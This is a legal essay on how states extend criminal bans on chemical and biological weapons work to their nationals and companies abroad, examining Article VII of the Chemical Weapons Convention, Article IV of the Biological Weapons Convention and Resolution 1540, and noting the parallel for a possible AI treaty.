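# Prosecuting nationals for chemical and biological weapons work abroad, and whether an AI treaty could do the same

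## Why a state's criminal law usually stops at its border, and when it follows its nationals

Nationality jurisdiction is a state's power to apply its criminal law to what its nationals do abroad. Suppose a chemist's home country makes it a crime to produce nerve agents such as sarin. The chemist moves to a country with no such law, rents a laboratory and makes a kilogram of sarin. The host country can't prosecute, because the chemist has broken none of its laws. The home country can't either if its law covers only what people do on its own soil, so the chemist can return without facing charges. Nationality jurisdiction lets the home country prosecute by extending its ban to its nationals abroad. The main treaty on chemical weapons already obliges states to extend their bans in this way. A treaty restricting AI would face the same problem, since a firm could move forbidden work to a country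 that permits it.

The gap can also arise when the host country does ban nerve agents, if the chemist gets home before anyone makes an arrest and the home country's constitution forbids it to extradite its own citizens. In *International jurisdiction law*, a survey of how states use these powers, Ryngaert writes that the traditional reason for nationality jurisdiction is that, without it, people could commit crimes abroad and find safety at home.

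### Making rules, trying cases and using force

A state's criminal law usually stops at its border because a crime mainly threatens public order in the place where it happens, as Ryngaert observes, and most of the evidence is likely to be there too. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, writes in *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) that states traditionally exercised jurisdiction mostly within their own territory and only exceptionally over nationals who travelled. It found that claims of jurisdiction over conduct abroad had become increasingly common as more people crossed borders and multinational companies multiplied.

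"Jurisdiction" refers to three different powers. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, takes the definitions from an influential American summary of the law. A state prescribes when it makes law that applies to people, property or conduct. It adjudicates when its courts or tribunals apply that law to someone. It enforces when it compels compliance, for instance by arresting a suspect or seizing equipment.

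International law gives states fairly wide freedom to make laws about conduct abroad but strictly limits their power to enforce those laws there. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927. A French steamer had collided with a Turkish vessel on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer once the steamer reached Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. But the court left states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws at home to events elsewhere. Ryngaert thinks that states have since become more cautious than the judgment requires, and now look for a recognised ground before they legislate for conduct abroad. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*,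 leaves the theoretical question open but similarly concludes that a state must be able to point to a sufficient link between itself and the matter it wants to regulate.

So the chemist's home country may pass a law against making sarin anywhere in the world, but its police may not raid the laboratory. Oxman explains that a state may not arrest someone in another state, or perform any other governmental act there, without that state's consent. Well before an arrest, investigators also need the host authorities' acquiescence or consent, and preferably their help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016).

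States have sometimes ignored the rule. After Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Argentina and took him to Israel for trial, the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation. Courts in France, Israel and the United States have held that they can still try someone who was abducted. Oxman notes that these decisions have drawn criticism and regards the point as unresolved. Ordinarily, the home country has to wait for the chemist to come back or ask the host country to send the chemist home.

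### The links that give a state jurisdiction

Lawyers usually list five links between a state and an act, any one of which can support a criminal law. More than one state may have a link to the same act.

- Territory: a state may punish what happens on its soil, whoever does it. If someone starts a crime in one country and completes it in another, both can claim it.
- Nationality of the offender: a state may punish its own nationals for what they do anywhere. Lawyers also call this active nationality or active personality.
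- Nationality of the victim, or passive personality: a state may try a foreigner who harms one of its nationals abroad. Ryngaert considers this arguably the most controversial of the five.
- Protection of the state: a state may punish foreigners whose acts abroad threaten its security or its basic functions. Espionage and counterfeiting its currency are the usual examples.
- Universality: any state may try certain grave crimes with no link to its territory, its nationals or its victims. Piracy is the oldest case, and genocide, torture and war crimes are later ones.

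Some lists of the grounds for jurisdiction include an effects doctrine, under which a state claims power over conduct abroad that causes substantial harm inside its territory. Most disputes about that doctrine concern economic regulation, such as competition law.

Few of these links apply to a chemist who has made a nerve agent but not yet used it. Nobody has died, so no state can claim a victim, and no harm has reached any state's territory. The protective principle requires a threat to a particular state. Manufacture is not one of the standard universal crimes, although a few states have chosen to claim wider jurisdiction. *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, records that Sweden had by then claimed the power to try breaches of the treaty by anyone, anywhere. While a prosecution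 could still prevent an attack, only the host country and the chemist's own country have a plain claim, and the host country in this example has no law against the work.

### A power that every state accepts and few use fully

Hardly anyone disputes that a state may legislate for its nationals abroad. Oxman traces this power to the idea of a state, which consists of a territory and a permanent population, and reasons that a state with authority over its territory also has authority over its population. In 1998 the OPCW's Director-General called the rule "universally accepted", but added that states differ in how far they use it.

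The main argument for punishing nationals for crimes they commit abroad has been allegiance. A state may take up its nationals' cause when another state wrongs them, so they arguably owe it respect for its laws wherever they are. Ryngaert finds this argument limited, because a crime abroad may not affect public order at home, and some scholars reject the whole principle of punishing such crimes on that ground. Ryngaert defends the principle for other reasons. Someone who offends abroad may offend again at home, and the host country may reasonably expect the home country to take some responsibility for its nationals. The scholar Frédéric Mégret adds a duty towards victims abroad. The objection about public order seems weaker for nerve agents than for hotel theft, because a country has reason to worry about a national who has learned to make sarin and may come back.

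States differ a good deal in how they apply their criminal law to nationals abroad, and part of the difference follows legal tradition. Common-law states, whose systems descend from English law and rely heavily on judges' decisions, have tended to claim this power only for very serious crimes, one crime at a time. Civil-law states, whose systems rest on comprehensive codes on the continental European model, more often write a general rule into the penal code.

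Fournier, Curran and colleagues (2017), in *Comparative Study of National Legal Frameworks Governing Criminal Accountability for Offences Committed Abroad*, compared 20 legal systems for the Swiss foreign ministry. All 20 could prosecute their nationals for at least some crimes abroad. Leaving universal jurisdiction aside, they sorted as follows:

| How the law reaches crimes abroad | Legal systems |
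|---|---|
| Crime by crime, with no general rule | Australia, Canada, Ghana, Japan, Nepal, United Kingdom, United States |
| General rule only | Burkina Faso, China, Ethiopia, Italy, Russia |
| General rule plus special lists of crimes | Bangladesh, France, Germany, India, Pakistan, Rwanda, Senegal, Spain |

Ghana and Nepal had the narrowest laws. Ghana could try a citizen for a crime abroad only if the offender worked for a state institution, committed murder or misused public funds, and Nepal could do so only for corruption. Legal tradition does not fully explain the differences, since Bangladesh, India and Pakistan inherited English law and still adopted broad general rules. The table shows the range of approaches, but its proportions may not hold for the rest of the world, because the Swiss team chose the 20 systems by taking the ten largest contributors of troops to UN peacekeeping and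 its ten largest funders.

In a crime-by-crime system, a statute that doesn't mention conduct abroad will probably not cover the chemist. American courts, for example, presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. A general rule may cover the chemist without special drafting, but it can come with conditions. Italy ordinarily requires that the crime carry at least three years' imprisonment, and Bangladesh and Pakistan require the government's consent to the prosecution. In 1998 the OPCW advised states with either system to say expressly in their chemical weapons laws that those laws apply to conduct abroad.

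### People, companies and the nationality of a company

So far the offender has been a human being, which the law calls a natural person. A legal person is a company or other body that the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Companies own much of the equipment and money for weapons work, but the chemical weapons treaty's duty to cover conduct abroad applies only to natural persons. International law would allow states to cover companies too. The International Law Commission treats nationality jurisdiction as extending to corporations, and Gibson and Shirazyan (2012), in *The UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, apply it to any company that has its seat in a state or is registered there.

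Those two tests reflect the same split between legal traditions. Many common-law countries use the place of incorporation, meaning the state under whose law the company was formed. Many civil-law countries use the seat, which is roughly the head office. A company that incorporates in one country and has its head office in another can therefore be claimed as a national by both.

A third test, who controls the company, is much more contentious. In *Barcelona Traction*, the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim on behalf of shareholders in a company that was incorporated in Canada and did business in Spain. Most of the shareholders were Belgian, but that did not entitle Belgium to act on the company's behalf. Because the case concerned a state's right to protect a company, it does not settle whether a state may punish a company that its nationals control. The United States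 applies some of its sanctions to foreign companies that Americans control. Other governments have protested, but Ryngaert reports that Washington has not ended the practice.

Suppose the chemist works for a firm. If the firm is incorporated at home and has opened a laboratory abroad, it is still a national of the home country, which may apply its criminal law to both the firm and the chemist. If the firm instead sets up a subsidiary under the host country's law, with a head office there, the subsidiary is foreign under both of the usual tests, even if the parent owns every share. The home country can still prosecute the chemist, and it can prosecute the parent for what the parent itself did. To prosecute the subsidiary, it would have to base its jurisdiction on the parent's control, and it should expect that claim to be disputed.

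### Dual criminality

Many states also require dual criminality, which means that an act must be a crime in both of the states concerned. This requirement can prevent a state from trying its own national for something done abroad, or from obtaining evidence or the suspect from another state.

If a home country tries its nationals only for acts that are also crimes where they were committed, it cannot try a chemist who chose to work in a country with no ban, which can defeat the purpose of the law. More than half of the 20 systems that Fournier and colleagues studied impose this condition on at least some prosecutions of their own nationals. Ethiopia always imposes it. France imposes it for lesser offences but not for the most serious class, and Germany generally requires it but exempts a list of crimes. India and Pakistan do not impose it. Ryngaert sees no sign that international law demands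 the condition, so states that adopt it do so by choice.

The condition is defensible because people can fairly expect to live by the law of the place they are in, and a host country may have permitted the act deliberately. Oxman raises the worst case, in which one state forbids what another requires. Some lawyers conclude that the state where the act takes place should generally have priority.

The home country cannot solve the problem at the second point by changing its own law. It can drop the dual criminality requirement from its own trials, but the host country may still refuse to search the laboratory or extradite the chemist for something its own law allows. In its 1998 note, the OPCW warned that legal assistance often depends on the act being punishable in both states, and that large differences in penalties could also obstruct it. The remedy is for both countries to criminalize the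 same conduct, which is a large part of what a treaty can achieve.

### The three texts

Three international texts now push states towards such common crimes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force in 1997 and had 193 parties in December 2025, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*. It obliges each party to apply its criminal law to its own nationals wherever they do prohibited work. The convention does not itself create the crime, so each party has to pass implementing legislation, the national law that carries out a treaty. The chemist might therefore find a country that has joined the convention but has not made the work a crime.

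The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins for hostile use, and about 190 states are party to it. It has no body like the OPCW, and it does not expressly require its parties to apply their criminal law to their nationals abroad.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network showed that private suppliers could spread weapons technology. The resolution binds all 193 UN members, including those that never joined either convention. They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit any non-State actor, meaning a person or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority, from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution does not specify whether those laws must apply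 to a state's nationals abroad.

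## What Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires

Because the Chemical Weapons Convention binds only states, Article VII obliges each party to impose the bans in Article I on people and companies through its own law. Its first paragraph sets out a general duty to adopt "the necessary measures" to implement the convention, followed by specific duties in subparagraphs (a), (b) and (c), of which only (c) covers what people do abroad.

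### The duties in Article VII(1)

Subparagraph (a) requires a party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" on its territory from doing anything that the convention forbids to a state, and to enact "penal legislation" to that effect. The ban covers companies as well as people, and foreigners as well as citizens. It also covers other places under the party's jurisdiction, which include ships and aircraft that fly its flag, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis* of the convention. In *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, which examines a late draft with nearly the same wording, Gestri (1991) also includes the territorial sea, but notes that foreign merchant ships have a right of innocent passage there, so a coastal state may not be free to stop one carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to another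 country.

The U.S. government records that the negotiators understood the word "penal" to include criminal, civil and administrative law, provided that the law carries penalties. The OPCW took a similar view in 1998, when it accepted either criminal or administrative sanctions. Countries whose courts cannot convict a company of a crime can therefore fine it instead. A party could also arguably comply without making every breach a crime. Article VII sets no minimum sentence, but in 1996 the secretariat preparing for the OPCW's creation advised states to make penalties severe enough to deter people, and pointed out that some laws already provided for life imprisonment.

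Under subparagraph (b), a party must "not permit" prohibited activity in any place under its control. The U.S. government reads this as a rule for places that a party controls but has no jurisdiction over, such as occupied territory. Gestri gives military bases abroad as another example. Unlike (a), this subparagraph does not mention penal legislation.

Subparagraphs (a) and (b) both depend on where an activity takes place, as do similar provisions elsewhere in the convention. During the negotiations, delegations could not agree whether a state that owns part of a company "controls" a chemical agent the company develops in another country. According to the U.S. government, they found it easier to agree on what it means to control a place, so they wrote the provisions in terms of places.

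Subparagraph (c) covers a party's nationals wherever they act. The party must extend the penal law it enacted under (a) to prohibited activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality, in conformity with international law".

Article VII(1)(c) creates no new offences because it only requires a party to "extend" its existing law to its citizens abroad. Any gap in that law therefore also exists for citizens abroad.

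"Anywhere" includes the territory of states that never joined the convention and areas under no state's jurisdiction. The clause has no exception for host countries that allow the work. A party that required dual criminality before trying its citizens would therefore not meet the requirement whenever the host country had no ban.

The phrase "natural persons, possessing its nationality" excludes companies and foreigners, even foreigners who lived in the country for twenty years before working abroad.

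The phrase "in conformity with international law" preserves the ordinary limits on jurisdiction, so the home country is still not allowed to send police to a laboratory abroad. Gestri cites another limit, proposed by the lawyer Ian Brownlie, under which a state should not force its citizens abroad to break the law of the country they live in. A ban on making nerve agents would force them to break that law only if the host country ordered them to make some.

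### How companies dropped out

In its 1998 note, the OPCW stated that subparagraph (c) covers natural persons "as distinct from legal persons". The negotiators knew that this left out companies. They held consultations on jurisdiction in 1990, and the Conference on Disarmament (1992), the Geneva body that negotiated the convention, published the chairman's summary. Delegations generally accepted that a state has jurisdiction over everyone on its territory, including companies. They disagreed about how far states were "able and/or willing" to enact penal laws for their nationals abroad, whether people or companies. They wanted the duties to be comprehensive, but not beyond what states could fulfil.

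The 1990 draft had no provision on nationals abroad. The 1991 draft had one, limited to natural persons. The U.S. government describes the result as a compromise between supporters and opponents of applying the convention abroad. The compromise covered only individuals because states argue less about a person's nationality than about a company's.

Those arguments were recent and bitter. In 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline from Siberia. The European Community protested that Washington was regulating companies "not of U.S. nationality". Britain and France forbade their own companies, including subsidiaries under American control, to obey the order, and a Dutch court ordered one such subsidiary to deliver its equipment. Gestri, who recounts the dispute, found it hard to imagine that governments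 that had fought American claims to control foreign subsidiaries would write similar claims into a weapons treaty.

That dispute was only about foreign subsidiaries, but the negotiators left out all companies. A branch abroad, unlike a subsidiary, is part of the parent company and shares its nationality. Gestri therefore proposed that the convention require each party to ban companies incorporated under its laws from doing prohibited work anywhere, and expected no special objection. The final text contains no such requirement.

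Gestri called the omission a "lacuna" and warned that companies could get round the convention by working in states that had not joined it. Western nationals already controlled companies in developing countries, particularly India, that had reportedly sold large quantities of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states.

A late change made the text stricter for companies. In the draft of January 1992, the duty to enact penal legislation appeared only in subparagraph (c), which concerned natural persons. The final text puts it in subparagraph (a), which also covers legal persons. A country must now penalize its companies for making chemical weapons at home, but it need not penalize them for doing so abroad.

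The formula has had some influence. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons, later drafted a treaty that would make work on these weapons an international crime. Its *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* finds a similar duty concerning nationals abroad in Article 9 of the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines.

### The conduct that national law must cover

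Article VII does not contain its own list of crimes. It refers to "any activity prohibited to a State Party", so the list comes from the rest of the convention, mainly Article I. National law has to forbid people to:

- develop, make, acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, or transfer them to anyone;
- use them;
- take part in military preparations to use them;
- use riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare;
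- assist, encourage or induce anyone else, "in any way", to do something that the convention prohibits.

The ban on assistance is the broadest. It can cover a chemist who never enters the laboratory but sends instructions, recruits staff or finds a supplier, whether the help goes to a terrorist, a company or a foreign government. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), a set of sample provisions for legislators, also includes offences of conspiracy and attempt, which Article I does not mention.

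Article VII makes no exception for people who work for the state. Sims (2003) argues in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention* that national laws must bind government scientists, soldiers and the politicians who instruct them. Britain added a section to its Chemical Weapons Act 1996 to make this clear, after campaigners pointed to similar provisions in Australia and Canada.

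All these offences depend on the convention's definition of a chemical weapon. Under Article II, every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical) is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

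Under the convention's definition, whether a toxic chemical is a weapon depends on its intended use. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is not a weapon, but it becomes one if the manager plans to release the gas in a crowded station. The definition also covers poisons that nobody has yet invented. The convention lists particular chemicals in three schedules, but these mainly determine what companies must declare and what inspectors check. Sims warns that a national law banning only the listed chemicals would not fully carry out Article VII.

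This breadth means that prosecutors have to prove a purpose, and the quantity involved can help them do so. The OPCW's kit suggests requiring traders to alert the authorities when they doubt a customer's intentions, and treats an order too large for any likely peaceful use as a warning sign. For munitions and equipment, the test depends on design instead of the owner's plans. An artillery piece that could fire gas shells is not a chemical weapon unless its makers designed it specifically to fire them.

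The OPCW's kit leaves a blank in each offence for the accused person's state of mind, and gives "intentionally, knowingly, recklessly, or with gross negligence" as examples. Each party fills in the blank, so two parties could both carry out the convention and still reach opposite verdicts on a supplier who suspected what a customer was doing but never asked.

### The OPCW's model clause

The OPCW and its predecessor have offered two versions of a clause covering nationals abroad. The 1996 model law, which the OPCW reprinted in its 1998 note, extends the prohibitions in a single sentence to "acts or omissions by a national" of the state outside its territory. Because the sentence does not limit "national" to natural persons, it could also cover companies in a country whose law counts them as nationals.

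The 2010 version is more elaborate and, for companies, narrower, because it applies to a "natural person". It covers acts outside the state's jurisdiction that would be offences inside it. The law treats the person as having acted inside the state's jurisdiction if the person is a national or the state controlled the place. This legal fiction is useful because it gives a court no reason to ask whether the host country also banned the work.

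A state that copied the 2010 clause word for word would leave a small gap in its law. Even in places the state controls, such as occupied territory, the clause covers only individuals, while the duty in subparagraph (b) to "not permit" prohibited work there is not limited to individuals. The state would have to stop a company's work there by some means other than this clause. The OPCW cautions that the kit's provisions are illustrations, not a model for states to copy into their laws.

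### A chemist, an employer and a foreign colleague

Suppose a chemist, the chemist's employer and a foreign colleague make sarin abroad for use as a weapon. The chemist is a citizen of the home country, which has joined the convention. The employer is a company registered and headquartered there, and it runs the foreign laboratory through a branch. The colleague is a citizen of a third country, which has also joined.

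If the laboratory is in a State Party, the host country must have a law under (a) that covers everyone involved, including the employer. Under (c), the chemist's and the colleague's home countries must also each cover their own national. The chemist's home country has no duty to cover the colleague, who is not its national, or the employer's work at the laboratory, because the employer is not a natural person.

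If the laboratory is in a country outside the convention, Article VII places no duty on that country. The chemist's home country must still extend its criminal law to the chemist's work there, and the colleague's country must do the same for the colleague. But no party has to extend its criminal law to the employer for running the laboratory.

| Who acts, and where | Laboratory in a State Party | Laboratory in a non-party |
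|---|---|---|
| Chemist, at the laboratory | Host country under (a); home country under (c) | Home country under (c) |
| Foreign colleague, at the laboratory | Host country under (a); colleague's country under (c) | Colleague's country under (c) |
| Employer, at the laboratory | Host country under (a) | Nobody |
| Employer, at its head office | Home country under (a) | Home country under (a) |

In the case in the bottom row, the employer may still be liable. If managers at head office approved the plan, paid for it or shipped the ingredients, the company acted on the home country's territory, where (a) applies to legal persons. The ban on assisting or inducing prohibited work could cover what they did, but prosecutors would still need to show what the managers knew. If the company left every decision to its staff abroad, the home country might have little to prosecute.

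If the colleague's country had also stayed outside the convention, no party would have to outlaw the colleague's work in a non-party. Even if the colleague then moved to the chemist's home country, the convention would not require that country to have a law allowing it to try the colleague. The OPCW (2014) told the United Nations that the convention neither requires universal jurisdiction nor prevents parties from claiming it.

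Moving the laboratory to a non-party also makes the law stricter for the chemist. Sarin is on Schedule 1, the most tightly controlled of the convention's lists. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention National implementing legislation*, a checklist of what national laws must contain, includes a ban on producing Schedule 1 chemicals anywhere outside the territories of States Parties. Unlike the general definition of a chemical weapon, this ban does not depend on purpose. A chemist who made a few grams in a non-party to test an antidote would break it, even though the same research could be lawful in a State Party, within strict limits.

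Few states remain outside the convention, so a more likely problem is a host country that has joined but has no law implementing it. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) lists 27 parties that have not reported one. Such a host may well be in breach of Article VII, but it could not prosecute the chemist under a law passed after the work was finished. Under a principle that the OPCW cited in 1998, courts may punish an act only if it was already punishable when committed. Much as in a non-party, whether the chemist could be prosecuted would depend on the home country's law.

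### Whether a state must prosecute

If the home country has passed the right law but its prosecutors do nothing when the chemist comes back, the country has not clearly broken Article VII.

In 1998 the OPCW argued that parties have a duty to enforce. It read subparagraph (b), under which a party must "not permit" prohibited activity, as requiring the party to enforce its ban, and said enforcement "would certainly mean criminal prosecution" when someone breaks the criminal law. Article VII(2) requires parties to cooperate and give each other "the appropriate form of legal assistance". The OPCW claimed that this allows either another party or the OPCW itself to ask a party to prosecute a suspect, and that the party "will have to respond". Sims similarly concludes that "not permit" requires states to be active, and is as strict as the duty to "prohibit and prevent" in the Biological Weapons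 Convention.

This argument has a serious weakness when applied to citizens abroad. Subparagraph (b) covers places under a party's control, which do not include a laboratory in another country. It may add to the host country's duties, but it cannot easily create a duty for the home country. The assistance clause does not create that duty either, since a state can respond to a request by declining it.

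The negotiating record also counts against reading "not permit" as strictly as Sims does. In 1990 delegations disagreed about how much a duty "to prohibit and prevent" private activity would require of them. Some suggested "not to permit" or "to prohibit" instead, according to the Conference on Disarmament. The final text uses both verbs and omits "prevent", which suggests that at least some negotiators wanted a lighter duty.

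On the opposing reading, Article VII requires parties to pass laws but not to prosecute, because the verbs in (a) and (c) are "prohibit", "enact" and "extend". In a 2011 paper, which the OPCW sent to the United Nations again in 2014, the OPCW's own lawyers wrote that the convention "only requires" parties to enact legislation that enables them to prosecute. This wording supports this reading, but the lawyers were answering a question about universal jurisdiction and may have meant only that parties need not try foreigners for acts abroad.

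Other treaties provide stronger evidence. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (1998), the Harvard Sussex Program's journal, cites earlier conventions on aircraft hijacking, aircraft sabotage and attacks on diplomats, which oblige a state to establish jurisdiction and then either extradite a suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. These treaties date from the early 1970s, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have used their wording but did not. The Harvard Sussex Program wrote its draft treaty partly to supply the missing obligations.

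Neither of the OPCW's papers settles the matter, because the organisation states in its 2010 kit that the only authentic legal references are the convention's text and the decisions of its policy-making bodies, in which the member states sit. The narrower reading of the text is more convincing for citizens abroad. The home country must have a law that makes prosecution possible, but it has no clear duty to bring any particular case. A party probably has a greater duty on its own territory, because a ban it never enforced would be hard to describe as one of "the necessary measures".

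A party that had a policy of ignoring its citizens' work abroad would be open to the same objection. Other parties could raise this with the OPCW's Executive Council, which may ask a state to correct the situation by a deadline. This compliance dispute would be between governments and would not put the chemist on trial.

The duty of legal assistance in Article VII(2) is similarly open-ended, because it doesn't specify which kinds of help a party must give or how another party should request them. In 1998 the OPCW suggested that states might negotiate a binding protocol to set out both. It expected the drafting to be difficult, but thought a protocol would leave states with fewer excuses for refusing to help. For example, many legal assistance treaties exclude military offences, an exclusion the OPCW considered plainly unsuitable for chemical weapons.

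## What the Biological Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 require

The Biological Weapons Convention deals with national law in one sentence, Article IV, which the UN disarmament office's page *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention* quotes. Article IV requires each party, in line with its own constitution, to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" five activities: developing, making, stockpiling, acquiring and keeping biological weapons. The article applies "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". Unlike Article VII of the chemical treaty, it does not mention nationals, companies or penal law.

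### Measures that need not be criminal laws

Article IV does not use the word "legislation", as Pearson and Sims point out in *National Implementation Measures* (1998). Most parties that had reported how they responded to it had either passed a law or decided that their existing laws were enough, but decrees, regulations and written instructions to the police can also count as measures. Jozef Goldblat and Thomas Bernauer, whom Pearson and Sims quote, argued in 1991 that the measures must provide for the "prosecution, trial and punishment of offenders". That is a sensible account of what a working ban needs, but the treaty does not use any of those words.

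Article IV covers private activity. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings, explains in CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) that the treaty binds states and not just governments, so it applies to everything done inside a party's borders, including in private laboratories.

Article IV is stricter than the corresponding duty in the Chemical Weapons Convention in one respect, because a party must "prevent" as well as prohibit. A country that banned biological weapons but let anyone buy anthrax cultures would meet only the duty to prohibit. Partly for this reason, governments discussing the article spend much of their time on laboratory security and export licences.

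In another respect it is narrower, because the five activities listed in Article IV do not include using a biological weapon, transferring one or helping someone else to make one. Article III does forbid the parties themselves to transfer such weapons or help others make them. Iran proposed amending the convention to mention use, and in 1996 the parties responded by reaffirming that the convention "effectively prohibited" it. In 2003 some governments suggested that national laws should expressly punish both use and assistance. The BWC Implementation Support Unit, the convention's small secretariat, records these suggestions in *Previous Agreements, Understandings and Proposals on Enhancing National Implementation* (2007) but notes that they have no formal status.

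### Whether "under its jurisdiction" includes nationals abroad

In 1992 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin three years later, sent a team to Zaire to help treat Ebola patients. Pearson and Sims report a claim that the team's real aim was to get a sample of the virus to culture in Japan. If its members had obtained one for use as a weapon, they would have acquired a biological agent outside Japan's territory and in a place Japan did not control. Whether Article IV obliged Japan to outlaw this depends on what "under its jurisdiction" means.

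Some of Article IV's wording favours a wide reading. It names territory, jurisdiction and control separately, so "jurisdiction" should cover more than territory, and international law accepts nationality as a ground of jurisdiction. The chemical treaty refers to a "place" under a party's jurisdiction, but Article IV does not use that word, which leaves room for jurisdiction over people. Goldblat and Bernauer may have read it this way, since they wanted national measures to bind "the natural and legal persons of the country concerned".

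But the word "jurisdiction" already adds something, because it covers ships and aircraft that fly a party's flag. The wide reading also goes too far, because international law lets a state claim jurisdiction over some foreigners abroad, such as those who threaten its security. If "under its jurisdiction" meant everything a state may lawfully regulate, Article IV would require each party to outlaw weapons work by those foreigners as well as by its own nationals. If it meant only what a state has already chosen to regulate, it would create no duty to extend the law to anyone. Article IV also requires a party to "prevent" weapons work under its jurisdiction, and Japan could hardly do that in Zaire without Zaire's consent.

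The parties' later statements count more heavily against the wide reading. In 1991 they invited one another to consider applying their measures to nationals abroad, which would have been odd if Article IV already required it. Their 2006 declaration lists acts by nationals anywhere separately from activity "under their jurisdiction", and attaches the condition "if constitutionally possible" only to the acts by nationals. Pearson and Sims, who know the treaty well, treated nationals abroad as a possible loophole that the parties still had to close.

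So Article IV probably did not oblige Japan to outlaw what the team might have done in Zaire, though Japan was free to do so. If the team had brought a sample back to Japan, the article would have applied in full.

### From an invitation to a call

The parties hold a review conference about every five years. When they can agree, the conference adopts a final declaration that goes through the convention article by article. The first two conferences, in 1980 and 1986, asked parties to send the UN copies of their laws. Few seem to have done so, but the UN had mislaid the file by 1991, so nobody could check how many.

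The 1991 declaration was the first to mention nationals abroad. In it, the third conference adopted an American proposal inviting each party "to consider, if constitutionally possible and in conformity with international law", applying its measures to acts anywhere by natural persons of its nationality. Pearson and Sims note that this closely follows the clause negotiators had drafted for the chemical treaty. The United States' own 1989 statute already covered its nationals abroad. The conference also introduced an annual form with twelve yes-or-no questions about national laws, but none asked whether those laws applied abroad.

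The fourth conference repeated the invitation in 1996. By then, the parties had begun to negotiate a protocol that could have made the duty binding. A draft from October 1997 would have required each party to prohibit its nationals from doing banned work anywhere, though, as in the chemical treaty, that clause covered only natural persons and not companies. The whole passage was still in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed, and the negotiations collapsed in 2001. The review conference that opened later that year never produced a final declaration, so the 1996 wording stood for ten years.

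In 2006 the sixth conference replaced the invitation to consider the idea with a stronger request. It "calls upon" parties to adopt measures, "including penal legislation", that apply to acts anywhere by "natural or legal persons possessing their nationality". The Seventh BWC Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reprints the text. The qualification about constitutions and international law remained. According to the Implementation Support Unit, individual governments had suggested in 2003 that national laws should apply abroad and cover offences by "corporate bodies". The new wording covers both points, and the conferences of 2011 and 2016 kept it in their final declarations.

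Since 2006, the parties to the biological treaty have asked one another to cover companies' acts abroad, which the binding clause in the chemical treaty does not require. The request may be broader partly because it is not binding. A government that opposed prosecuting companies for acts abroad could accept a request more easily than a duty, especially a request with an exception for constitutional difficulties.

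### The legal weight of the declarations

A review conference cannot amend the convention by adopting a declaration. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, treaty interpreters must consider later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning or application, and a declaration that all the participating parties accept can be evidence of such an agreement. The 2006 declaration, for example, states that the ban covers "naturally or artificially created or altered" agents, so a party would find it very hard to argue that the ban does not cover weapons made from synthetic viruses.

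The passage on nationals, by contrast, is a request rather than an interpretation, and parties may decline it on constitutional grounds. A party that ignores it therefore has not broken Article IV. UNODA's (2023) guide to implementing the convention likewise refers readers to the convention itself for their binding obligations.

Other parties can still quote the passage when they press a government to close a gap in its law. It also protects a state that extends its law to its nationals abroad. If a country prosecuted one of its companies for making biological weapons abroad, another party could not easily object to the principle, because it had joined in asking for such laws. It could still dispute the company's nationality.

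### The 2022 conference and the working group

The BWC's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records that delegates had a draft final declaration before them on the last day but could not reach consensus on it. They adopted only an account of their proceedings and a set of decisions, which neither repeated nor withdrew the 2016 declaration's passage on nationals abroad. That passage is therefore still the parties' latest agreed statement on the subject.

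In 2022 the conference created a working group, open to all parties, to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". National implementation is one of its seven subjects. The group works by consensus, and the conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if it could.

Its proposals on national implementation have been modest. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, the section on the subject has five paragraphs. They would encourage parties to:

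- update their laws on materials and research that have both peaceful and hostile uses;
- adopt voluntary codes of conduct and standards for managing biological risks;
- name a national contact point;
- look for overlaps with other international instruments;
- educate scientists and private laboratories about the convention.

The fifth paragraph would give the Implementation Support Unit resources to help governments that ask. The section does not mention penal legislation, nationals or acts abroad, so it is weaker on these points than the 2006 declaration.

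The group's discussions help explain this. According to CBW Events' *WG6 discussions on national implementation and mechanism details* (2025), delegates treated national implementation as each party's own responsibility, which limits what the parties can do collectively beyond encouraging and assisting one another. Some delegations stressed that laws need enforcement. The disagreements were over matters such as codes of conduct and whether export controls were too restrictive.

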